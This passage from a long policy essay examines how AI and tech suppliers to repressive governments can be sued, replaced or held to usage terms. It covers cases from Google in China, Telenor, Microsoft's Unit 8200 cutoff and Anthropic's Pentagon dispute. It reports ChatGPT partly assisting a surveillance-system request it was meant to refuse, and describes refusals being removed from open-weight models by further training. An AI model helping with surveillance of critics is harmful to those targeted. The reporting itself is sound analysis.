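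Barrett may well be right that legislators should decide who can sue over abuses abroad, and her opinion does not clear Cisco of the allegations. But under the ruling, the victims have a remedy only if Congress acts, and Congress has not written a clearer law since 2004.

### What a supplier can still be sued for

Plaintiffs rarely won under the 1789 law even before this ruling. A study that Sotomayor cites found that they had filed about 300 suits by 2022 and succeeded in 52. The law had more effect as a threat. The families of Shi Tao and another jailed Yahoo user sued Yahoo under both statutes in 2007, and Yahoo settled that November, a week after members of Congress denounced its executives at a hearing. The law firm White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) says such settlements may shrink now that companies have less to fear in court.

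Three weeks after the Cisco decision, the military contractor CACI (2026) told an appeals court that the ruling barred claims like those brought against it by three Iraqis whom American forces had held at the Abu Ghraib prison. A jury had awarded the three $42 million in 2024.

In *U.S. Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Narrows Human Rights Litigation Options*, Wang (2026) notes that victims can still sue under other federal or state laws, especially if some of the wrongdoing took place in the United States. An individual who tortures someone, or orders it, is still liable under the 1991 law. Foreign courts may go further. In 2021 French judges brought preliminary charges of complicity in torture against Amesys, which had sold an internet surveillance system to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya.

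An AI company that customised a model in California for a foreign police force could therefore still face a claim under state law, such as negligence. The victims would have to sue within California's deadline, which is usually two years for personal injury. They would also have to show that the model had helped the police find them, and the best evidence would probably be in the police's own files.

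## What users lose and rivals gain when a foreign service leaves

At the end of 2009 Google had about 40 percent of the Chinese search market, and Baidu had nearly all the rest. Within months after Google decided to stop censoring its results, people in mainland China could hardly use its search engine. Economists treat this as a natural experiment because the users had no say in the decision and researchers can compare them with similar people elsewhere who kept the service.

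Many of those users were scientists. According to *Information accessibility and knowledge creation*, a study of academic economists, the journal *Nature* surveyed almost 800 Chinese researchers just before Google left, and more than 80 percent said they used Google to find academic papers. After the exit, visits from Google to Wiley's online library of journals fell by around 30 percent.

### Research and patents without Google

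The study compares economists at mainland universities with economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan. It counts their articles in English-language journals from 2007 to 2017 and the citations to those articles, dividing credit for joint work among the co-authors. It then estimates how much worse the mainland group did after 2010 by comparing the change in its results with the change in the other group's, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

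Citations per author fell by 44 percent in the mainland group and by 25 percent in the comparison group. If the mainland economists had followed the same path as the others, they would have kept 75 percent of their earlier citations, but they kept only 56 percent. Since 56/75 is about 0.75, they ended up with roughly a quarter fewer citations than the comparison predicts. The study's full model also allows for lasting differences between individual authors:

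expected output = exp(*βTP* + author effect + year effect)

*T* is 1 for mainland economists and *P* is 1 from 2011 onwards, so *β* applies only to mainland economists after the exit. The proportional loss is 1 − exp(*β*). By this method, mainland economists lost 28 percent of their publications (a *β* of about −0.33) and 30 percent of their citations. The loss in publications is about 0.08 of an article per person per year, or about one article every twelve years.

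The quarter of economists whose earlier articles had the most citations on average published almost 40 percent less. Those with foreign co-authors published only 20 percent less, perhaps because colleagues abroad could tell them about new work.

There are reasons to doubt the exact figures. The researchers kept only people who had published both before and after 2010 and had not moved, which removed more than 39,000 people and left 1,141 mainland authors. The drop also appeared within a year, although journals often take that long to accept an article. The researchers suggest that articles close to acceptance stalled because their authors could not quickly look up what referees asked for. But they found no effect among economists who had published in the leading journals, though that sample was small. The overall effect also faded with time. The researchers call their comparison group "second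 best", because Google's exit affected the whole mainland at once.

*Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2022) compares Chinese firms that had cited foreign patents before Google's exit with firms that had not. It finds a large and lasting fall in the number and quality of new patents among the firms that had cited them. In one check, which dates the loss of Google from 2012, a firm that would otherwise have filed ten patents in a year filed about seven. Individual inventors lost far less, around 2 percent.

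The online appendix to *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* uses a search for an American patent number to illustrate what the firms had lost. Google returned pages about the patent, while Baidu treated the number as a parcel-tracking code on one occasion and an amount of foreign currency on another.

Firms that cite foreign patents probably differ from other firms in many ways, such as having more customers abroad. The model accounts for events that affected a whole industry or province, but something else that hurt firms with foreign ties at the time could still be mistaken for the effect of losing Google. Kong and colleagues found larger losses in regions with extra local web filters, which supports their explanation, but a test for the same pattern in the study of economists did not find it.

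Zheng and Wang, in *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (2020), studied the Chinese government's later block on all Google services, in June 2014. They matched inventors in China with inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore who had filed similar American patents. After the block, the Chinese inventors drew on a narrower range of technologies and their inventions lost economic value. The comparison leaves out inventors who filed only in China. The findings are also a little hard to reconcile with the other studies. If Google search had become almost useless in 2010, Chinese inventors should have had little left to lose in 2014. Perhaps they lost part of the service each time.

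Investors may have suffered too. According to *Panda Games* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2018), Chinese firms' announcements about foreign deals became more optimistic after Google left, while those about purely domestic deals did not change in the same way. The likely reason is that investors could no longer easily check a firm's claims about a foreign partner.

Google lost revenue by leaving China, and its Chinese competitors presumably gained much of it. According to testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, Google lost $32.5 billion in search revenue from 2013 to 2019, although any such estimate depends on how much of the market it would have kept.

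Each of these studies has weaknesses, but they cover different people, make different comparisons, and all find a loss. So the benefit to ordinary users in China, *B* in the earlier sum, was not trivial. It consisted of journal articles, patents and facts about foreign companies, which is rather different from what people usually mean when they say a foreign internet firm opens up a closed society.

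### What students did with free access

Chen and Yang (2019) tested the political claim directly in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. In late 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and gave a random group of them a free 18-month subscription to a fast service for bypassing the national firewall. The service normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

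Only 55 percent of the students who received nothing but this access activated it, according to the 2018 draft by Chen and Yang. Inattention doesn't explain this, since 86 percent of students who won a free account with a Chinese video site activated it within a week. About a quarter of the students who activated their access then hardly used it. Fewer than 5 percent of the remaining active users regularly read foreign news, which is under 2 percent of the students given access (0.55 × 0.73 × 0.05 = 0.02).

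However, the active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, especially Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. The researchers could not see what they read or watched there, so some users may have picked up political information that the study missed.

Another group received the same access along with four months of encouragement. For two months the researchers sent newsletters describing foreign news sites and how their coverage differed from that of Chinese media, but the newsletters had little effect. The researchers then set four short quizzes and paid $2.50 for each correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. The quizzes led students who had activated the service to read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ended, 23 percent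 of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

Reading foreign news changed students' views. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* reports that students newly exposed to it knew more about censored events, such as the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, and trusted the government 21 percent less. They were also 64 percent more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, but no more likely to protest. They passed on only some of what they learned. If a student knew about a sensitive event from foreign news, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly.

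These results count against the claim that a company informs people merely by being present. They suggest that most people will not look for political news, even when it is free and easy to reach, unless something first shows them it is worth reading. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association.

Two features of the experiment limit how widely its findings apply. At the more prestigious university, 22 percent of the participants already paid for a way around the firewall, and the researchers left them out of the random assignment. The students who most wanted uncensored news had therefore probably found it already. The experiment also required people to visit a foreign newspaper, whereas a search engine or chatbot can show political facts to someone who asked about something else. A user who asks a chatbot why a local factory closed might learn about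 a strike there, unless the company has agreed to leave the strike out of the answer.

### Telenor in Myanmar

Telenor, a telephone company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, had about 18 million customers in Myanmar when the army seized power in February 2021. The army demanded call records and location data, often for people it suspected of opposing the coup, and Telenor's subsidiary repeatedly complied. The army also pressed the subsidiary to activate technology for intercepting calls. According to Reuters, Telenor then sold the business to avoid European Union sanctions.

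Telenor chose M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, as the buyer. Telenor argued that a sale would protect its employees' jobs, keep phones working for customers, hospitals and banks, and preserve one operator independent of the army. But the authorities would approve the sale only if the business had a local owner. Shwe Byain Phyu, a Burmese conglomerate with past business ties to the army, ended up with a majority stake. The sale went through in March 2022. The network kept running under new owners, as Talisman's oilfield in Sudan had, but these owners also acquired records of who had called whom.

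Justice For Myanmar, a campaign group, told Norwegian police that Telenor had transferred surveillance equipment that was under sanctions to a subsidiary of M1. The group said Telenor had installed and maintained the equipment from 2018 to 2021 and connected it to the state's surveillance centre.

The Dutch research group SOMO complained about the sale to Norway's National Contact Point, a state body that examines companies' conduct under the guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. SOMO acted on behalf of 474 Burmese organisations, whose names it kept secret for their safety. During mediation, Telenor and SOMO agreed that every option for selling carried severe risks for customers, the 734 local employees and society.

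The Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement SOMO on behalf of 474 CSOs vs. Telenor ASA* (2025) found that Telenor had been wrong to systematically put its own employees ahead of everyone else at risk. It also found that Telenor would probably have had better ways to protect people after the coup if it had studied the worst risks and planned for a possible exit when it entered the country. The contact point recommended that Telenor help pay for a fund to support people whose digital records put them in danger, but it cannot order compensation. Telenor (2025) disputed several of the conclusions and stressed that the army bore the main responsibility for the abuses.

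The legal claims grew in April 2026, when a Swedish non-profit sued Telenor in Norway over data on at least 1,253 phone numbers. The Open Society Justice Initiative, which supports the case, says the Norwegian parent company explicitly recommended handing over the data in some instances. The claimants link the data to the execution in 2022 of Phyo Zeya Thaw, a former member of parliament, and to the jailing of the activist Aung Thu. They want about €9,000 for each customer. In September a district court agreed to hear the claim as a class action, according to Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken*.

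That same week, police searched Telenor's headquarters on suspicion that the company had aided crimes against humanity and broken sanctions (The Straits Times, *Norway police investigate Telenor over suspected crimes against humanity in Myanmar*, 2026). Telenor replied that employees who disobeyed would have risked prison, torture or death, and that it had "no real choice". In October a customer filed a complaint with the body that supervises Norway's compliance with European rules, saying the Norwegian authorities had failed to protect his data during the sale (Digi.no, *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether Telenor is liable.

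Telenor seems to have had no good options left by the summer of 2021. If it had stayed, it would have faced more orders for data and more pressure to switch on the interception system. By selling, it gave up all control over the records and equipment. Shutting down the network would have cut off millions of people during a violent crackdown, and the army might have punished the staff. Telenor had more freedom before the coup, when it decided what equipment to connect to the state's surveillance centre and how to plan for leaving.

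An AI company that keeps its servers outside the country can end the service and delete its users' conversations without finding a buyer or asking the government's permission. A company that stores its users' conversations in a data centre it has built inside the country could end up in Telenor's position.

### When OpenAI blocked China

OpenAI never officially offered ChatGPT in China, but many Chinese developers used its models through its API. In June 2024 the company told them that it would start blocking this access on 9 July. Within days Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Zhipu offered to help OpenAI's customers switch to their own models, with free usage and technical help.

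Switching was fairly easy. A developer had to direct the software to a different model, rewrite some of the instructions and test the results, though anyone who had paid to customise an OpenAI model had to start that work again. Some customers did not have to switch at all, because Microsoft went on selling OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese businesses from data centres outside the country. (Anthropic's later rule on Chinese-owned companies was an attempt to close a different gap, the use of foreign subsidiaries.)

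Nobody seems to have studied this block as closely as Google's exit, so it is uncertain how many customers moved or what they lost. Rivals made their offers quickly, which shows that they wanted the business and had something to sell. They were already cutting prices before the announcement, and the block does not account for everything Chinese developers achieved afterwards.

Users who moved to a Chinese chatbot probably lost the most on political subjects. Gazzetta's test of DeepSeek showed that a Chinese model may contain the relevant facts and still leave them out of its answers. A skilled developer can undo some of this in an open-weight model by training it further, as the American company Perplexity did with a DeepSeek model in 2025. Developers cannot legally do this for a chatbot that serves the public in China.

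### How replaceable are American suppliers?

In the earlier sum, *s* stood for the share of the harm that rivals' products would do if a company left. It depends on how long the customer has to wait and how well the replacement works:

*s* = *q*(1 − *m*/*T*)

Here *T* is the number of months the customer would have used the original product, *m* is the number of months before a replacement arrives, and *q* is the replacement's monthly harm as a share of the original's. If a police force would have used a system for 36 months but gets an equally effective one after six, *s* is 1 − 6/36, or 0.83, so the refusal prevents a sixth of the harm.

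For face recognition, *s* is probably close to 1. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, finds that China is especially strong as an exporter of this technology. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to buy it from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. The paper does not find the same pattern in AI imports from the United States. Its data cannot show that the purchases caused repression, since a government facing protests may buy cameras and arrest people for the same reason. But they do show that a government turned away by an American supplier has an established alternative. Microsoft's refusal to put face recognition on cameras across a capital city may therefore not have prevented its use there.

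Ordinary language models are about as easy to replace. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they were months behind the strongest American ones. A ministry can use a downloaded model to translate intercepted messages, summarise informers' reports and write propaganda, because these tasks do not require the latest model. An American company that refuses such work is unlikely to deny the ministry the capability for long.

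The answer is less clear for the strongest models. If a ministry wants something that only the best current model can do, and an open-weight rival needs six months to match that model, the refusal delays the ministry by six months. The American developer will usually have released something better by then, so the ministry may stay behind for as long as the refusal lasts. How much that protects anyone depends on the task. The lag hardly matters for sorting messages by the writer's political views, and *q* stays near 1. It probably matters more for breaking into dissidents' phones, because phone makers can use the newest models to find and repair the same flaws first.

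A government that uses an open-weight model also needs the computing power to run it. A few machines might be enough for a ministry to analyse one activist's messages, but reading everyone's would take a great many advanced chips, which are harder to replace.

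## Can an AI company hold a government customer to its terms?

In October 1970, two Polaroid workers, Caroline Hunter and Ken Williams, began a campaign that took seven years to get the company out of South Africa. Until then, Polaroid continued doing business there under conditions. Within weeks of the first protests, it told staff that it would stop selling any product, including film, "directly or indirectly" for the pass system, according to Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid*. Polaroid also sent four men to inspect its South African distributor, Frank & Hirsch.

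In 1971 Polaroid announced what it called an experiment in South Africa. It would keep selling to private companies there but not to the government, as Facing History & Ourselves' *What Is Ethical?* explains, and it would promote better pay and education for black South Africans. Polaroid advertised the experiment in full-page ads in the major American newspapers, according to African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement*. *The World Is Watching*, a history of the episode, argues that the experiment helped inspire Sullivan's code.

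In 1977 Boston Globe reporter Robert Lenzner revealed that Frank & Hirsch had been selling the South African government film for passbooks. Polaroid's managers denied knowing about the sales. On 21 November Polaroid cut its ties with South Africa, and UW Oshkosh's *Polaroid presence in South Africa* calls it the first major American firm to leave for political reasons.

To enforce a condition on a sale, a company needs a clear rule, a way to detect breaches and the power to stop supply. Polaroid had a clear rule and eventually stopped supply. But it could not track the film after it reached the distributor, Frank & Hirsch, and it had reason to doubt what the distributor told it. In 1970 Polaroid had praised Frank & Hirsch for treating black staff equally, but Frank & Hirsch told a Johannesburg newspaper that South African law would hardly allow such a policy. Sullivan's monitors later relied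 on what managers told them in much the same way.

A little arithmetic shows why a condition fails if any part is missing. Suppose a ministry would gain *G* from a forbidden use and would lose *C* if its supplier cut it off. Let *p* be the chance that the supplier finds out, and *k* the chance that it then stops supply. The threat deters the ministry only if

*p* × *k* × *C* > *G*.

A ministry might gain $10 million from a forbidden use and lose $60 million (*C*) if the company cut off its service. If the chance of discovery (*p*) and the chance that the company then cuts off service (*k*) are both one half, the expected loss is $15 million. That is more than the gain, so the ministry has a reason to comply. If the chance of discovery falls to one in ten, the expected loss is only $3 million. A vague rule lowers *k* because the two sides will argue about whether it was broken. *C* depends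 on how easily the ministry can replace the service, and a ministry that can move to a rival within a week loses very little.

### What a supplier can see, change and switch off

An AI company that hosts its own model is much better placed to enforce its terms than Polaroid was. Every request passes through its computers, so it can search for signs of abuse, adjust the model and close an account the same day. It still cannot see what a customer does with an answer, or who is using a product that another firm has built on the model.

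A cloud provider knows how much storage and computing power a customer buys, and in which country. It could often find a way to read the customer's files too, but it promises not to, and few hospitals or banks would use it without that promise. If it learns some other way that a customer has broken its terms, it can close the customer's subscriptions.

The best public evidence about a model running on a government's own systems comes from the United States. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in a lawsuit between them, describes the arrangement. Once Anthropic has given the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. One safeguard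 gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. The usage policy is therefore only a contractual promise.

A developer keeps some influence over a model it hands over, because training affects which requests the model refuses. These refusals work without any monitoring, but they are crude. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control, an American health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts the agency needed for its work, and Anthropic and its partners had to resolve the problem. A government that holds a model's parameters may also be able to remove the refusals with further training, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's model.

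Anthropic has to train a new model to update Claude, whereas a software firm can repair an existing program. A supplier to a sovereign deployment can therefore withhold the next version, but the customer keeps the one it has. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withhold the next version from a particular customer, because anyone can download it.

| Deployment | What the supplier can see | What it can change | What it can switch off |
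|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Prompts and answers | The model and its filters, at any time | Any account |
| Ordinary cloud | Bills and usage records, but by policy not content | The services it offers | Storage, computing and AI subscriptions |
| Sovereign deployment | Little, unless the contract provides for reports | Only later versions | Usually nothing it has already delivered |
| Open-weight model | Nothing | Only later versions | Nothing |

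Contracts vary, and a supplier that maintains a government's servers will see more than the table shows. But a usage policy is generally hardest to enforce in the deployments that governments find most reassuring.

### What OpenAI learned from its users' prompts

OpenAI regularly reports on the abuse it finds on ChatGPT. Its *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes how the company banned several users who appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One wanted project plans and publicity for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. Another asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records, so that the authorities would know when "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, were travelling.

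A company selling cameras or storage would probably never have seen these plans. But OpenAI could not tell whether any government body had used either tool, because the users had asked only for documents, not for help building or running the tools.

The model's refusals were not always complete. In a case from OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), users asked for the outline of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store them and send out warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing the data but did not suggest how to collect it. Someone building such a system could have found that advice in a textbook, but the model still helped a little with a project it should have refused entirely. OpenAI later banned the accounts.

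In another case, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The plan included hostile comments on social media and complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts. ChatGPT refused. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the user came back a few weeks later for help with a status report. The report indicated that the campaign had gone ahead anyway, probably with Chinese models running on local machines. OpenAI's researchers then found hashtags from the report in posts on X and other sites.

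The same user's reports described a much larger effort to silence critics in China and abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) estimates that the effort involved hundreds of staff or more and thousands of fake accounts. The operation's methods included forging documents and impersonating American officials to frighten dissidents.

This is unusually direct evidence about whether a customer refused by one AI company can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI avoided helping to plan the campaign against Takaichi, but its refusal delayed the campaign by a few weeks at most. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could detect the operation and warn the public, whereas the developer of a downloaded model would never have noticed it.

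These users were also poor at hiding what they were doing. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so they had got in without permission, and their activity looked like that of individuals rather than institutions. A ministry with a contract could split a surveillance project into harmless-looking tasks, and its staff would be less likely to paste in a report explaining their purpose. OpenAI's cases include only those it caught and chose to publish, so nobody can work out from them how much abuse it misses.

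Monitoring also puts innocent users at risk. A company that can read a policeman's prompts can also read a dissident's, and the government may order it to hand over its records, as China did with Yahoo's records on Shi Tao. A company that monitors for abuse in a repressive market should keep those records abroad and delete them quickly.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The case is the best-documented example of a cloud company enforcing its terms against a foreign security agency. Whether Israel counts as a repressive market is bitterly disputed, and this case cannot settle that question.

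The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) summarises the newspaper's findings. Unit 8200 had stored calls from Gaza and the West Bank since 2022 in its own "customised and segregated area" of Azure. The system could record millions of calls a day. Leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to the unit. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft says its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know what kind of data the unit intended to store.

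In May 2025, before the Guardian's article, Microsoft announced that internal and external reviews of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza. After the article, it ordered another investigation and hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which worked with outside technical consultants.

The investigators did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft's practice is to leave customers' files closed to protect their privacy. They relied instead on financial records, internal documents, emails and messages, which showed that the defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. This supported parts of the Guardian's account, but it is hard to tell from a storage bill whether a customer is storing phone calls or tax returns. Smith told staff that the newspaper's sources outside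 Microsoft "had information we could not access".

On 25 September 2025, seven weeks after the article, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI subscriptions. It gave Israeli officials a chance to show that their use had complied with its terms. The rule against mass surveillance was clear enough, and Microsoft had the power to enforce it. But Unit 8200 had been storing the calls for about three years, and journalists, not the company, discovered it, as with Polaroid's film.

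The cut-off may not have hurt the unit much. Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, and the recordings appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after the newspaper's first report. In the earlier formula, *C* was small. Palestinians whose calls were in the archive may have gained nothing, although Microsoft was no longer helping to store those calls.

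Microsoft closed the matter in mid-2026 by publishing a summary of the investigation and a list of changes. It promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, reassess sensitive work when political circumstances change, and give staff more guidance on its rules. Employees can also now report suspected misuse anonymously, which might have helped in this case if anyone at Microsoft knew what the unit was storing. A Palestinian who suspected a breach could not use the channel, because it is only for employees.

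Microsoft is also reviewing how it handles security clearances in some countries outside the United States. It gives little explanation, but the likely problem is that an engineer with a clearance may know what a military customer is doing and be unable to tell head office. South African subsidiaries similarly could not tell their parent companies about their obligations to the army. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had examined whether its Israeli branch was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The head of the branch, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, and several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too. The company's summary does not mention these departures.

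EFF, the digital rights group that had resigned from the Global Network Initiative, thought Microsoft had gone further than its competitors. But it complained in May 2026 that the company had not explained exactly which services it had suspended, or what would prevent further abuse. With Amnesty International and three other groups, it asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business connected with serious violations. The closing summary still does not identify the suspended services or explain how Microsoft would detect a similar archive today without opening it or relying on press reports.

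Microsoft could do a little more without reading anyone's files. It could require a military customer to state in advance what kind of data it will store and roughly how much, then ask questions if the volume is far higher than stated. A customer could lie, but then Microsoft would have a clearer breach to act on.

### A contract that rules out cutting off the customer

Amazon and Google may not be free to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 they won a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services to Israeli government agencies and the military for an initial seven years. The Guardian later obtained Israeli finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and investigated the deal with two Israeli outlets. Their report in Pearls and Irritations, *'No restrictions' and a secret 'wink'*, found that the companies had agreed not to restrict how Israel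 uses their products, even when the use breaches their terms of service.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, the companies also cannot suspend or withdraw access over such a breach, and this protection covers security services and military units. If so, the agreement sets *k* to zero, and how much the companies find out makes no difference.

The reported contract also covers cases where a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell anyone. The company must then secretly signal to Israel which country is involved. The Jerusalem Post reports that if the company cannot legally do that, it must pay Israel 100,000 shekels within 24 hours. The payment would presumably alert Israel to the order.

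Both companies deny evading any legal obligation. A Google spokesperson told the Guardian that the company's terms of service and acceptable use policy govern the contract. That does not necessarily contradict the documents, because a customer can be formally bound by a policy that the supplier has promised not to enforce by cutting off service. A spokesperson for one of the companies also said that it could not see its customers' workloads. If so, it would struggle to discover a breach.

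Israeli officials wanted these terms because they expected legal challenges over how the technology was used in the West Bank and Gaza. Microsoft had no Nimbus contract, and Globes reports that defence units have since moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google. A customer that expects to break a supplier's rules has reason to prefer a supplier that cannot enforce them. If one company is strict, the worst business may therefore just move to its less strict competitors, unless all of them refuse to sign such clauses.

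### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A government can also punish a supplier for insisting on its terms. In 2026 the US defence department showed how much pressure a powerful customer can apply, though the United States is not a repressive market by Freedom House's rating.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The surveillance ban did not protect foreigners, which matters when an American company describes its limits as a defence of human rights. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the law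 did not yet account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree or be declared a "supply chain risk" and shut out of defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The company refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed in March.

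Hegseth's department gave its reasons in a memo by Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about its use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had told the department that the company had no objection to that use. Michael's objection to the questioning would worry any company that wants to check on its customers, because a supplier that cannot see how its model is used has few ways to find out except by asking.

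The company sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August 2026 Rita Lin, the federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not meet that definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public and had failed to give the company a proper hearing first. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier.

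On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which dates from 2018. That law also covers the risk that a person may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that good intentions were no defence. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" such a change to Claude's design, as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

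Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever. A supplier to a sovereign deployment has the same leverage, and in this case the customer treated it as a threat.

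In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had meant to deal with secret sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning seems right, and it would apply to a human rights condition as much as to a rule about weapons.

The department's supporters also have a reasonable point. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that courts should give more weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. An elected government does have a stronger claim than a company to decide how its army fights. But that is a reason to let the government buy elsewhere, which Anthropic never disputed. The company had repeatedly offered to help the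 Pentagon move to another supplier.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force while the case continues. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to, because it had reversed several rulings of this kind since 2018.

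Holding to its terms was expensive for Anthropic. It told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries. The Pentagon found a replacement within hours, when OpenAI announced a deal with it. But Anthropic kept its two limits, and a court protected it from the widest ban. A company that tried the same in the Emirates would face a government that Freedom House gives no points for judicial independence. Its local staff might also be in danger, as Telenor's were in Myanmar.

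### What to settle before delivery

A company should secure the means to enforce its terms before delivery, when it has the most leverage. Risk scores like those in Claude Gov could offer a way to check on a sovereign deployment without reading its prompts. A contract could require the customer to send an outside auditor a monthly count of prompts that look like political profiling. A ministry could falsify the count or run the work on another model, but more people would have to cooperate, and one of them might disclose it.

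The company can also sell each version for a limited period and make the next one depend on the auditor's report. This would restrain a customer that needs the newest model, but not a police force that only wants to sort messages.

The contract should explicitly give the supplier a right to suspend service, without requiring it to prove a breach in the customer's own courts first. Some governments will refuse, and the reported Nimbus terms show that a large buyer can demand a ban on suspension instead. A company that accepts such a ban should stop presenting its usage policy as a safeguard, because the customer can ignore the policy without losing service.

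Outsiders exposed the breaches at both Polaroid and Microsoft, so a company should make it easier for outsiders to detect and report them. It could publish which security agencies it serves and what it forbids them to do, and take reports from exiles, journalists and the people under surveillance as well as from its own staff. A government may well insist on secrecy, as Israel did with Nimbus, and a company that agrees would be giving up the method of detection that has worked best so far.

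## What AI companies have agreed to in the Gulf and China

American AI companies have announced a series of deals in the Gulf but published hardly any of the contracts. Outsiders know the terms mainly from press releases, official statements and a few leaks, and most of these concern the United Arab Emirates. The leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in China, so the dispute there is about Chinese companies that buy access through subsidiaries abroad.

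### Who controls Stargate UAE

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025 with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. It expected the first 200 megawatts of the one-gigawatt project to start running in 2026. G42 reportedly owns and pays for the site, while OpenAI and other American companies would supply and run the models and cloud services. The contract is unpublished. Chavez found in October 2025 that the Emirates had broadly promised to keep American technology from leaking, but that the Emirates and the United States had not settled the details or how to enforce them.

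Under a preliminary agreement between the governments, the Emirates could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year. American companies operating in the country would get 400,000 and G42 the other 100,000. OpenAI's usage policy applies only to people who use OpenAI's models, so if G42 ran an open-weight model on its own chips, OpenAI would have no control over how it used those chips.

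When OpenAI launched its programme of country deals, it defined democratic AI partly as "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control", according to The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"*. A useful human rights condition would require much the same. But the public accounts of OpenAI's Emirati agreements include no term that would put this into practice, such as a ban on profiling critics. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told the magazine that companies should not confuse a government with its people. She argued that if a state denies its citizens free expression, a company that supplies it with AI helps it to consolidate control.

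### A ChatGPT for the Emirati government

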